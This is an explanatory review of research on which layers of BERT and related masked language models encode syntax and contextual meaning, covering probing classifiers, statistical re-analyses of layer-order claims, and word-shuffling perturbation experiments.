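# Which Layers of Masked Language Models Encode Contextual Meaning: Evidence from Perturbing the Context

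## Masked language models and their layers

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in October 2018. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and then revises those vectors in a series of steps called layers. A word's vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words at first, but by the end it depends on the whole sentence. Other programs can then use it to answer questions or pick out names.

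Somewhere between a masked language model's input and output, a word's vector comes to carry the word's contextual meaning, which is what the word means in the given sentence beyond what it means alone. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, scored phrases by how far their vectors moved when the context changed. Later layers, though not always the last, worked best, and Li and Lu conjectured that those layers hold richer semantic information. Judging that conjecture requires knowing what a layer does and what it would mean for a layer to "hold" information.

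### Learning from hidden words

The training recipe comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). A program splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. It then picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a special mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The network has to predict the original token in all three cases. Because the marker never appears in ordinary text, using it for only some of the picked tokens reduces the mismatch between training and later use.

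A prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to raise the probability of the correct token. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage follows another in the source text.

Both tasks grade only what comes out of the top. No part of the training assigns grammar to layer 5 or meaning to layer 10. If the layers divide the work, they do so as a by-product, and only experiments can show how. (The last layer is a partial exception, since its vectors feed the word prediction directly.)

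### From token to contextual vector

Layer 0, the input embedding, gives each token the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. In "The bank raised its fees" and "The bank eroded last winter", "bank" is the same token in the same position, so its layer-0 vectors are identical. In "Last winter the bank eroded", the token vector would be the same, but the sum would differ because "bank" is in a different position.

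Layer 1 then mixes in the neighbours by attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer design that BERT follows. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it in a few steps. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token in the sentence, "bank" included, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

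Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into weights. Each layer of BERT-base runs twelve of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results.

A simplified example, with two-number vectors and no matrices, shows why "bank" ends up with different vectors in the two sentences. Suppose "bank" draws only on itself (weight 0.8) and on its verb (weight 0.2). Its vector starts as (1, 1) in both sentences, while "raised" is (4, 0) and "eroded" is (0, 4). Attention then yields (1.6, 0.8) for "bank" in the first sentence and (0.8, 1.6) in the second. The difference comes entirely from the verb, since the starting vector for "bank" and the weights are the same in both sentences.

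The layer adds this result to the old vector, which gives (2.6, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.6). This addition, called the residual connection, carries the old vector forward. BERT rescales the sum after each addition using layer normalisation, an order that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN, so the old vector is carried forward in rescaled form. The second half of the layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately and moves no information between words. It also has a residual connection and a normalisation.

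Layer 2 repeats these steps with its own matrices. The vector for "raised" now contains some information about "fees", so "bank" can get that information both directly from "fees" and through "raised". After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at a masked position into probabilities over the vocabulary.

Each layer mixes a fairly small amount from other tokens into a token's vector. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the vector that leaves the attention half of a layer into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then compares their lengths. The share from other tokens averages about 19% in BERT-base. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward half, but it suggests that the vector changes only a little at each step.

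Four models recur in the experiments:

- BERT-base has 12 layers above layer 0, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters.
- BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.
- RoBERTa, from Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, is BERT with a revised training recipe, after its makers found the original "significantly undertrained".
- Multilingual BERT has 12 layers and, as *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) describes it, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages with one shared vocabulary.

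A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the model's total number of layers, which allows comparisons between models of different depth. For example, layer 6 of 12 in BERT-base and layer 12 of 24 in BERT-large both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### Syntax, semantics and the labels in between

Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences, including word order, agreement between words, and grouping. In "they watched a film this afternoon", the words "a film" form a unit, called a constituent, while "film this" does not and is called a distituent. Semantics is the meaning of words and sentences. "The bank raised its fees" and "The bank lowered its fees" have the same syntax but different semantics.

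Many experiments sort their labels into these two categories and compare how well each category does at each layer, but some labels fit either. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built ten tests for sentence vectors and classed the tense of the main verb and the number (singular or plural) of the subject as semantic. They reasoned that a model that treats words as unanalysed units has no access to their endings, so it must rely on what the sentence denotes, such as whether the event is in the past. They conceded that the boundary is "somewhat arbitrary". Their reasoning is weaker still for BERT, because its tokens sometimes split an ending off from its word.

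The linguist Kibort sorts features differently in *Typology of grammatical features*, assigning a feature to syntax if it takes part in agreement or government, that is, if one word fixes the form of another. English number passes this test because the verb changes with the subject, as in "the lawyer betrays" and "the lawyers betray". Tense in many familiar languages fails, since nothing else in the sentence has to change to match it. Tense is therefore semantic under both sortings, while subject number moves from semantics to syntax. However, Kibort and Corbett, in *Number*, define number by quantity, which is a matter of meaning. They point to the British "the committee have decided", where a singular noun takes a plural verb because a committee is several people.

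If a study finds that its semantic labels are predicted best from late layers, the result may depend on whether it classed subject number as semantic. Such labels also need not involve contextual meaning. "Lawyers" is plural in any sentence, so the word's layer-0 vector can be enough to predict the label.

### Four findings behind one phrase

Researchers say "layer L encodes X" on four different grounds. An example in the style of *Spying on your neighbors* (2020), which tests what one word's vector reveals about another word, makes the differences clear. The sentences "The lawyer betrayed the judge" and "The lawyers betrayed the judge" differ only in the number of the subject, which is X in this example. The verb "betrayed" has the same form and position in both, so its layer-0 vector is the same, and anything its vector reveals about the subject's number in later layers must have come from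 context.

A sensitivity test changes X and measures how far the layer's vectors move. The change is called a perturbation, and the distance between the layer's representations of the original and altered inputs is called the distortion. Li and Lu calculate distortion as ‖H − H′‖² / T, the sum of the squared differences between the old and new vectors' entries, divided by the number of words. However, replacing "lawyer" with "lawyers" changes the token as well as its grammatical number, and a new token is likely to disturb its neighbours whether it is singular or plural.

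A **contrast** subtracts the distortion caused by a matched change that leaves X alone, here replacing "lawyer" with "attorney". Li and Lu's method depends on a similar comparison. They expected the vectors to move less when the tested span is a constituent than when it is a distituent, and they first put spans of different lengths on a common scale because length itself affects distortion. A contrast is less reliable when the match is imperfect. "Attorney" is also more formal than "lawyer", so part of the difference could come from formality.

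A property is decodable from a layer if a classifier can predict it from the layer's vectors. To test this for grammatical number, researchers freeze the model, collect the layer's vectors for many sentences, and train a classifier, called a probe, to tell singular from plural. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that a successful probe establishes a correlation between the vectors and the property, but not whether the model's own predictions depend on that property. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) points out that the property may be decodable only because it correlates with another variable that the model does use. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a property can be easy to decode and still account for little of the representation.

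To test for **use**, researchers remove or alter X in the layer and check whether the model's output changes. Removing X is called ablation. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognising the intentions of drones, states as a formal proposition that decodability does not imply use. A readout can recover a property from a representation even when setting that property to any value leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Whether a model uses a property can also depend on what it is predicting. It might rely on subject number to predict a hidden verb but ignore it when predicting a hidden adverb.

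Some invented numbers show how far these can diverge. Suppose the vector for "betrayed" had only two entries, with these values at two layers of some network:

| Sentence begins | Layer 4 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer betrayed | (10, 0.1) | (2, 1) |
| The lawyers betrayed | (4, −0.1) | (2, −1) |
| The attorney betrayed | (4, 0.1) | (2.5, 1) |

At layer 4, the plural causes a distortion of 6² + 0.2² = 36.04 and "attorney" causes one of 36, so sensitivity is high but the contrast is a negligible 0.04. A probe would still identify grammatical number perfectly from the sign of the second entry. At layer 9, the plural causes a distortion of only 4 and "attorney" causes one of 0.25, so the contrast rises to 3.75, while the probe's accuracy stays the same.

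Suppose the sentence continues "and ___ sorry", and the model must choose between "was" and "were". If the second entry is set to zero at layer 9, the model can no longer choose correctly. Doing the same at layer 4 has no effect, because later layers retrieve the number from the noun again. Layer 4 therefore scores nine times as high as layer 9 on sensitivity, layer 9 scores higher on contrast and on use, and the probe does equally well on both. Papers on this one network could reach different conclusions about where it encodes number without any of them containing a mistake. Even the nine-to-one ratio is suspect, because layers differ in the scale of their vectors and in anisotropy, the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions.

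### What a layer holds and what it adds

The residual connection also makes probe results ambiguous, because a layer can pass on information without adding any. If a probe predicts subject number equally well at layers 8 and 9, layer 9 may have added nothing. The amount of information present at a layer (the level) is therefore different from the amount the layer adds (the increment), and the two can peak at different layers.

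Both the information at a layer and the information a layer adds can be measured in bits. If singular and plural are equally likely, a vector that determines which is correct carries one bit about number. For example, the vector for "betrayed" might carry 0 bits about the subject's number at layer 0, 0.7 at layer 3, and 0.9 at layers 6 and 9. Of these four layers, 6 and 9 carry the most information, but layers 1 to 3 together added 0.7 bits, layers 4 to 6 added 0.2, and layers 7 to 9 added none. Belinkov describes a measure based on such differences called information gain, which is the information a representation carries about a label minus the information that remains after a chosen function is applied to the representation. Subtracting the information at the layer below follows the same logic.

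The increment a layer "adds" is a gain either in the information held in one word's vector or in how easily that information can be read. Each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer below, so the vectors of a sentence, taken together, cannot gain information about it from one layer to the next. The words that settle the sense of "bank", for example, are all present at layer 0. The vector for "bank" can still gain information, because attention brings it over from other positions. Information can also become easier to read, so that a simple classifier succeeds at layer 6 where it failed at layer 2.

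Distortion at one layer may originate in an earlier layer. If replacing "lawyer" with "lawyers" changes the vector for "betrayed" at layer 3, the residual connections pass much of that change to later layers, so a large distortion at layer 9 may come mostly from layer 3.

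## Trained classifiers for syntax and semantics

The view that BERT handles syntax in its middle layers and semantics in higher ones comes mostly from probes trained in 2019. The proposed order comes from the "classical pipeline" of language software, in which a program tags each word's part of speech, parses the sentence, works out who did what to whom, and finally links pronouns to what they refer to. If BERT's layers followed that order, we would expect to find contextual meaning in the later layers, which worked best for Li and Lu.

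### Edge probing

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested the idea with edge probing, a method that puts different linguistic tasks into one format. A classifier receives the vectors of one or two spans of words from a frozen model, and it predicts a label for the span or for the link between the two spans. It gets no vectors from the rest of the sentence, so whatever it can tell about the other words must have reached the span's own vectors inside BERT. There were eight tasks:

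| Task | Invented example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "betrayed" | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | "betrayed the judge" | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "lawyer" and "betrayed" | subject of the verb |
| Entities | "Paris" | place |
| Semantic roles | "the judge" and "betrayed" | the one affected |
| Coreference | "the lawyer" and "she" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "the lawyer" and "betrayed" | was aware, existed afterwards |
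| Relations | "smoke" and "fire" | effect and cause |

A task may need information from several layers at once, so the classifier reads a weighted mix of them. For token i, the mix is

h(i) = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(i, ℓ), summed over layers ℓ = 0 to L

Here h(i, ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling factor, and the mixing weights s(ℓ) are positive numbers that sum to one. Training sets the weights separately for each task. Their average position is the centre of gravity:

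E_s = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

To separate what a layer adds from what it passes on, Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. The differential score of layer ℓ is the improvement when that layer becomes available:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

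E_Δ = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

Roughly speaking, the mixing weights track the level of usable information at a layer, while the differential scores track the increment.

On BERT-large, the tasks followed the order of the pipeline: part of speech first, then constituents and dependencies, then semantic roles, then coreference. People usually cite this result.

Two other results in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* fit less well with a neat division of syntax and semantics between layers. Semantic information was spread over nearly all the layers, whereas syntactic information was more concentrated. The apparent location of a property in BERT-large also depended on the measurement. Gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, in the bottom third of the network, but the mixing weights peaked in layers 9 to 20, in the middle and upper part. Both can be true, since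 many labels are easy to guess from a word and its close neighbours, and later layers can keep that information while putting it in a form that suits the classifier better.

Individual sentences can also depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the classifiers on BERT-base assign "toronto" a stable semantic role by layer 2 or 3, but change its entity label from a place to an organisation (the sports team) only in layers 3 to 7. The semantic role, which on average is resolved after the entity label, is resolved first here. Tenney and colleagues concluded that high-level information can lead the model to revise low-level decisions.

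### Ten tests on whole sentences

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used the ten tests that Conneau and colleagues had built for sentence vectors. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of BERT-base, using only the vector of a special first token that stands for the whole sentence. They also ran every test on an untrained BERT with random parameters, because even a random network passes on much information about its input. The last column below ranks the layers by how much trained BERT outperforms the untrained one.

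| Test | Type | Best layer | Accuracy there | Best layer relative to untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2% | 3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 4 | 69.8% | 4 |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 6 |
| Sequence of top-level constituents | syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 9 and 10 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 9 |
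| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 9 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 9 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 1 |
| A noun or verb randomly replaced | semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 12 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarised this as surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The surface part is easy to see in the table, but the separation between syntax and semantics is harder to see because four of the five semantic tests peak at the same layers as the syntactic tests (6, 7 and 9).

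In the last column, subtracting the untrained baseline moves top-level constituents up by two or three layers and object number down to layer 1. The object result looks like an oddity of the baseline, since the untrained network scored at chance in layer 1 and about 13 points higher in layer 2. But the ranking of layers changes so much with the choice of baseline that it is weak evidence of where these properties are encoded.

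In another experiment in the same paper, Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb of a sentence and trained classifiers to predict from the hidden verb's vector whether it should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and highest at layer 8, at 95.7%. With one such noun in between, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", accuracy was 40.4% at layer 1 and 75.7% at layer 8. With three or four, layer 9 was best, at around 50%. The number of layers needed to decode the same property well therefore depends on how hard the sentence is. As a result, two tasks can seem to be encoded at different depths because one dataset has longer-range examples than the other.

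The results on phrases are the hardest to fit into a simple account of Li and Lu's later layers. Jawahar and colleagues built a vector for each span from its first and last words, grouped the vectors into ten clusters, and measured how well the clusters matched the phrase types on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was best in layer 1, at 0.38, and had fallen to 0.16 by layer 8, whereas Li and Lu's scores identified constituents best in later layers. The results are compatible because a span's first and last words are nearly enough to tell whether it is a noun phrase or a verb phrase, while Li and Lu tested whether a span is a phrase at all. Together, they show that "phrase information" has no single location in BERT.

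### Parse trees in the geometry of a layer

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole parse trees. In a dependency tree, each word links to the word it depends on. In "The lawyer betrayed the judge", "lawyer" and "judge" both link to "betrayed", so they are two links apart, and each "the" is one link from its noun.

The structural probe learns a single matrix B for a layer and uses it to transform every word vector. Training adjusts B so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors,

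‖B·h(i) − B·h(j)‖²

comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words. To recover a tree for a new sentence, a program joins the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The score is the share of links that match the reference tree, ignoring their direction and labels.

Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT but not for their baselines. BERT-base did best at layer 7, with 79.8% of links correct, and BERT-large at layer 15, with 82.5%. The relative depths of these layers, 0.58 and 0.63, are fairly close. Of the 2019 results, this is the strongest evidence that the middle layers encode syntax, and it concerns the structure of the whole sentence, which is harder to guess from individual words than a part of speech. The experiment didn't test semantics, so it can't show that meaning comes later.

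### The 2022 re-analysis

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked the published scores statistically. They ranked Jawahar and colleagues' ten tests by the layer that scored best on each, then compared that ranking with the supposed order of surface, syntactic and semantic tests. They used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For all ten tests τ was 0.596, a moderate correlation, but without the two surface tests it dropped to 0.269. When they assigned each test a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, τ without the surface tests was 0.049.

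The best layer is often only slightly more accurate than the next best. Accuracy on tense varies by at most 0.3 points from layer 6 to layer 11, and another training run could reverse differences that small, so they are weak evidence that tense is encoded mainly in layer 9.

The result depends just as much on which tests are labelled syntactic. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that number and tense are arguably matters of grammar. Under Kibort's agreement criterion, number would count as syntactic, but tense would not. If subject and object number are relabelled as syntactic, τ for the same eight tests rises from 0.269 to 0.70, and if tense is relabelled too, τ is 0.60. Either would be a respectable correlation, but only two or three semantic tests would remain, and their ranking still depends partly on tenths of a point. The ten tests therefore don't support the 2019 order, but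 they don't justify confidently rejecting it either.

The edge probing results depended on the measure used. The expected layers of the eight tasks correlated with the pipeline order at 0.933 (this time a Pearson correlation, which uses the values and not just the ranks), but the centre of gravity, calculated for the same tasks on the same network, correlated at only 0.319. Niu and colleagues also found that tasks later in the pipeline had gains spread more evenly over the layers (departure from an even spread correlated with the pipeline order at −0.869), which alone could give those tasks a higher expected layer. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them.

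A few made-up tasks show the problem. Each gains 30 points in total over a 12-layer network:

| Task | Gains | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 at layer 1, 10 at layer 2 | 1.3 |
| B | 8 at layer 1, 2 at each of layers 2 to 12 | 5.4 |
| C | 15 at layer 1, 15 at layer 11 | 6.0 |
| D | 33 at layer 2, a loss of 3 at layer 12 | 1.0 |

Task B's expected layer is four layers above task A's, although layer 1 contributes the most to both. Task C has an expected layer of 6, but adding layer 6 doesn't change its score. All of task D's gain comes from layer 2, yet a small loss at the top pulls its expected layer down to 1. Such losses shouldn't occur if scores measured information alone, since each classifier has access to everything the previous one had. In the real data they were common and substantial. Tenney and colleagues attributed them to overfitting, which can happen when an extra layer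 adds distracting features. If so, the gains partly measure how well the classifier generalises.

Niu and colleagues also objected to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers only give an order. The step from layer 2 to 3 need not involve as much processing as the step from 10 to 11. This objection seems less damaging than the problem of spread, because one could treat each layer as one step of processing and read the expected layer as an average number of steps. Even then, tasks B and C have no location that the average could represent.

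### GridLoc

The re-analysis introduced a new probe, GridLoc, which learns weights over the tokens of a sentence as well as over the layers. GridLoc can weight the layers differently for each sentence, while Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights were the same for every sentence. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten sentence tests with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each seed, for a total of 600 results per test.

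The correlation between the top-weighted layer and the supposed order was 0.503 across all ten tests and 0.134 without the surface tests. The top-weighted layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tests and 2.4 layers for tense. On the test with swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another.

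GridLoc's weights over tokens were much more stable. For tense, it put most of its weight on the verb, or on the piece of the verb that carries the ending. It put most of its weight on the subject noun for subject number, and on the replaced word for the replaced-word test. So for three of Jawahar and colleagues' five semantic tests (tense, subject number and object number), the classifier can rely on a word's form without contextual meaning.

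The exception was tree depth, for which GridLoc weighted prepositions most at low layers (3.2 on average) and nouns at middle layers (7.3), although both parts of speech belong to the same step of the classical pipeline. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights like GridLoc's show what a classifier relies on, so these layer figures are suggestive at best.

### What the 2019 claim keeps

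The evidence supports the lower end of the order. Surface properties are easiest to read from early layers in BERT-base, and the statistical tests support this. The agreement experiment shows that local grammatical information also tends to become available in earlier layers than information that depends on distant words. Parse trees are easiest to recover from layers a little above the middle.

The order isn't specific to English either. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained probes for four tasks on a Dutch BERT and on multilingual BERT and found roughly the same progression in both. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in multilingual BERT than in the single-language models, so a layer number found for one model doesn't carry over to another. A closer look at part-of-speech tagging also cast doubt on how neat the pipeline is.

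There is much less evidence that the top layers encode semantics. Edge probing found semantic information across most of the network, and most of the "semantic" sentence tests peak alongside the syntactic ones. The best remaining evidence is the replaced-word test, in which a classifier must detect whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original. This requires information about which words fit the context, and accuracy rises from 49.9% at layer 1 to 60.7% at layer 6 and 65.2% at layer 12. This is at least compatible with Li and Lu's conjecture. However, judging whether a word fits its context is also very close to BERT's training task, so the peak at layer 12, which feeds the word prediction, may reflect that task more than any general encoding of meaning.

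### Control tasks

These results also depend on how much the classifier learns by itself. A powerful enough classifier could memorise that "lawyer" is a noun and "betrayed" is a verb, and then score well on any layer that lets it tell the words apart.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how well a classifier can do by memorising labels. In a control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned a label that it keeps throughout the data. "Lawyer" might always have label 3 and "judge" label 8. The labels have no linguistic content, so a classifier can only succeed by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large classifier gets 95% on part of speech and 90% on the control task, while a simple one gets 93% and 70%. The simple classifier is slightly less accurate, but its result is far better evidence about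 the layer because its selectivity is 23 points, compared with 5 for the large one.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to 25 language models. They found that linear classifiers were more selective than small neural networks, as Hewitt and Liang had found for ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT.

Differences in selectivity between layers can be misleading. If individual words are easier to identify in early layers, a probe can also memorise their labels more easily there. Selectivity can then rise with depth because later layers lose information about word identity, without any gain in grammatical information or in accuracy on the real task. High selectivity also doesn't show that BERT uses the probed property. Researchers test that by removing the property, as in amnesic probing.

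### Probing work since 2025

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to trace how BERT builds a parse tree. It used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside small phrases, such as a subject noun phrase, had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This held across all four sentence types. GPT-2, which predicts each word from the preceding ones only, showed little difference between the two kinds of link.

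This fits the earlier evidence that local information comes first, but it uses the average that Niu and colleagues criticised. The expected layer for the main-verb structure would also be higher if its gains were more spread out across layers, even without any bottom-up construction. The training was repeated with five random seeds, which guards against noise but doesn't solve this problem. The paper's curve for the whole tree is more informative. The share of correct links levels off around the middle layers, and it doesn't fall afterwards because each classifier reads a mix that includes all the earlier layers. The upper half of BERT therefore adds little to the probe's ability to recover a tree.

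The same paper linked mistakes in subject-verb agreement to the layer at which the main-verb structure appeared. BERT-base tended to fail when the structure appeared unusually early, and BERT-large when it appeared late. This is thin evidence for an "optimal" layer, because the two models showed opposite patterns and there were only 16 failures in 1,000 cases for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large.

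Li and Subramani tested 25 models, from BERT-base and BERT-large to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, mainly to find out whether modern models resemble BERT. They trained classifiers to predict each word's lemma (the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (the grammatical form, such as past tense or plural). Linear classifiers identified the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell steadily with depth. Among the English models, it fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy on inflection stayed at 90% or above in nearly every model and layer, though it was somewhat lower for Turkish, at 85% to 92%.

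For these two properties, modern models repeat the BERT pattern. But the comparison doesn't cover parsing, semantic roles or coreference, so it doesn't show whether they also repeat the order of the pipeline. It is also limited evidence about meaning. A small neural network still recovered many lemmas where a linear classifier failed, so part of the decline is a change in how the vectors encode the word. And a vector that identifies its word less clearly hasn't necessarily gained contextual meaning.

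The flat curve for inflection helps explain why Jawahar and colleagues' accuracy on tense rose from 82.2% at layer 1 to 90.0% at layer 9. Li and Subramani read the vector of the word itself, where the grammatical form is easy to decode from the start. Jawahar and colleagues read the vector of the sentence's first token, which receives information about the verb's tense through attention. The rise in accuracy may therefore reflect this information moving to the first token rather than BERT computing the tense.

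The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues, a newer method, reverses the usual direction of probing by using linear regression to predict a layer's vectors from linguistic features. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the features fail to predict. Removing one group of features and refitting shows how much that group contributed beyond the others. These contributions are on a common scale, so they can be compared across properties, unlike accuracies on separate tasks.

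For BERT-base, the syntactic features included each word's part of speech, dependency label and depth in the parse tree, and the lexical features were ready-made word vectors. Removing the lexical features increased the error more than removing the syntactic ones at every layer. Removing the syntactic features also increased the error, so BERT encodes syntactic information beyond which words tend to be nouns or verbs. The ranking is less certain than the finding that both groups contribute, because the size of each contribution depends on how rich its features are, and the syntactic group also included word position and sentence length.

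Shen and colleagues use the same lexical vector for a word in every sentence. Any part of BERT's representation that depends on which sense of "bank" is meant is therefore left in the unexplained variance, unless the syntactic features happen to predict it.

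## Shuffling and swapping words

Probing only works for properties that someone has labelled, and part of a probe's accuracy may come from the classifier, which a sensitivity test doesn't need. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, borrowed the sensitivity approach from neuroscience, where researchers alter a stimulus in a controlled way and record how the brain's response changes. They reordered English sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with parse trees, and measured how much this distorted the representations at every layer of BERT-base and four related models.

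### Three ways to reorder a sentence

The table shows the three perturbations on one sentence. It has ten words, because the treebank counts the possessive "'s" as a word.

| Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit |
| Shuffle blocks of 1 word | market pessimism the 's Detroit in The gloomy reflects outlook |
| Shuffle blocks of 3 words | The market 's gloomy outlook in pessimism reflects the Detroit |
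| Shuffle blocks of 7 words | outlook in Detroit The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy |
| Swap two phrases | the gloomy outlook pessimism reflects The market 's in Detroit |
| Swap two non-phrases | The gloomy outlook in reflects the market 's pessimism Detroit |
| Swap neighbours inside a phrase | The market 's pessimism reflects the outlook gloomy in Detroit |
| Swap neighbours across a boundary | The market 's pessimism the reflects gloomy outlook in Detroit |

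Block shuffling cuts the sentence into blocks from left to right and shuffles the blocks. Alleman and colleagues used every block size from 1 to 7. Words inside a block keep their neighbours, so large blocks preserve local context. They also disrupt the sentence less overall. In the example sentence, which has nine pairs of neighbours, shuffling single words can separate all nine pairs, blocks of three can separate only three, and blocks of seven only one. Less distortion from large blocks would therefore be unsurprising, and the layer at which the distortion begins is more informative.

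A phrase swap exchanges two constituents that have no smaller constituent inside them, such as "The market 's" and "the gloomy outlook". The control swap exchanges two spans of the same lengths that cut across phrase boundaries. Both swaps move the same number of words, but only the control swap breaks phrases apart.

Swapping two adjacent words allows a finer test, based on tree distance. In a constituency tree, each word is attached to the smallest phrase that contains it, and that phrase is attached to the next larger one. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Gloomy" and "outlook" are attached to the same phrase, so their distance is 2. The path from "reflects" to "the" goes up to the verb phrase, down to "the gloomy outlook in Detroit", down to "the gloomy outlook", and down to "the", so their distance is 4. For adjacent words, the tree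 distance minus two is the number of phrase boundaries that the swap breaks.

### A distance with a random reference value

A layer represents a sentence of T words as T vectors of d numbers each. (If BERT splits a word into several tokens, the word's vector is the average of theirs.) Alleman and colleagues calculate distortion in four steps:

1. Standardise each of the d dimensions by subtracting its mean at that layer and dividing by its standard deviation, using figures for the whole treebank.
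2. Undo the reordering, so that the vector for "gloomy" lines up with the vector for "gloomy" in the original sentence.
3. Take the Frobenius norm of the difference, which means squaring every difference between entries, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
4. Divide by √(Td), so that longer sentences and longer vectors don't automatically produce larger values.

In one formula, for layer ℓ:

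D(ℓ) = ‖Z(ℓ) − P⁻¹ Z̃(ℓ)‖ / √(Td)

Z and Z̃ are the standardised representations of the original and the reordered sentence, and P⁻¹ reverses the reordering P. Without standardisation, a layer with larger numbers would show more distortion just because of their size. Subtracting the mean also removes any direction that all the layer's vectors share, which is one source of anisotropy. Without P⁻¹, layer 0 would already show a huge distortion because each position now holds a different word.

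The standardisation also gives the scale a reference point of √2, or about 1.41, which is the value expected if the reordered sentence's vectors were unrelated to the original ones. In that case, each entry and its counterpart would be independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent draws add, so the difference would have variance 2, and because its mean is 0, its average square would also be 2. The squares of all Td differences would add up to about 2Td, so the norm would be about √(2Td), and dividing by √(Td) gives √2. For the ten-word sentence in BERT-base, Td is 7,680 and the calculation is 123.9 / 87.6.

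The same reasoning applies to values below √2. If the original and reordered entries have a correlation of r, their average squared difference is 2 − 2r, so the distortion is about √(2 − 2r). A distortion of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and a distortion of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. A reordered sentence still contains the same words, so we normally expect its distortion to stay below the random value.

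### Results by layer

Shuffling single words or small blocks of words distorted BERT's representations in the early layers. Shuffling large blocks caused little distortion until the deeper layers. This suggests that an early layer's vector for "gloomy" depends mostly on nearby words, which stay nearby when large blocks are shuffled, while a deeper layer's vector also depends on words further away.

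Swapping two phrases caused less distortion than swapping two non-phrases of the same lengths. This held even for the vectors of words that hadn't moved, so phrase boundaries affect the representation of the whole sentence. Swapping verb phrases distorted it more than swapping noun phrases. Verb phrases tend to be longer, but a clear difference remained in the middle layers after Alleman and colleagues controlled for the number of swapped words.

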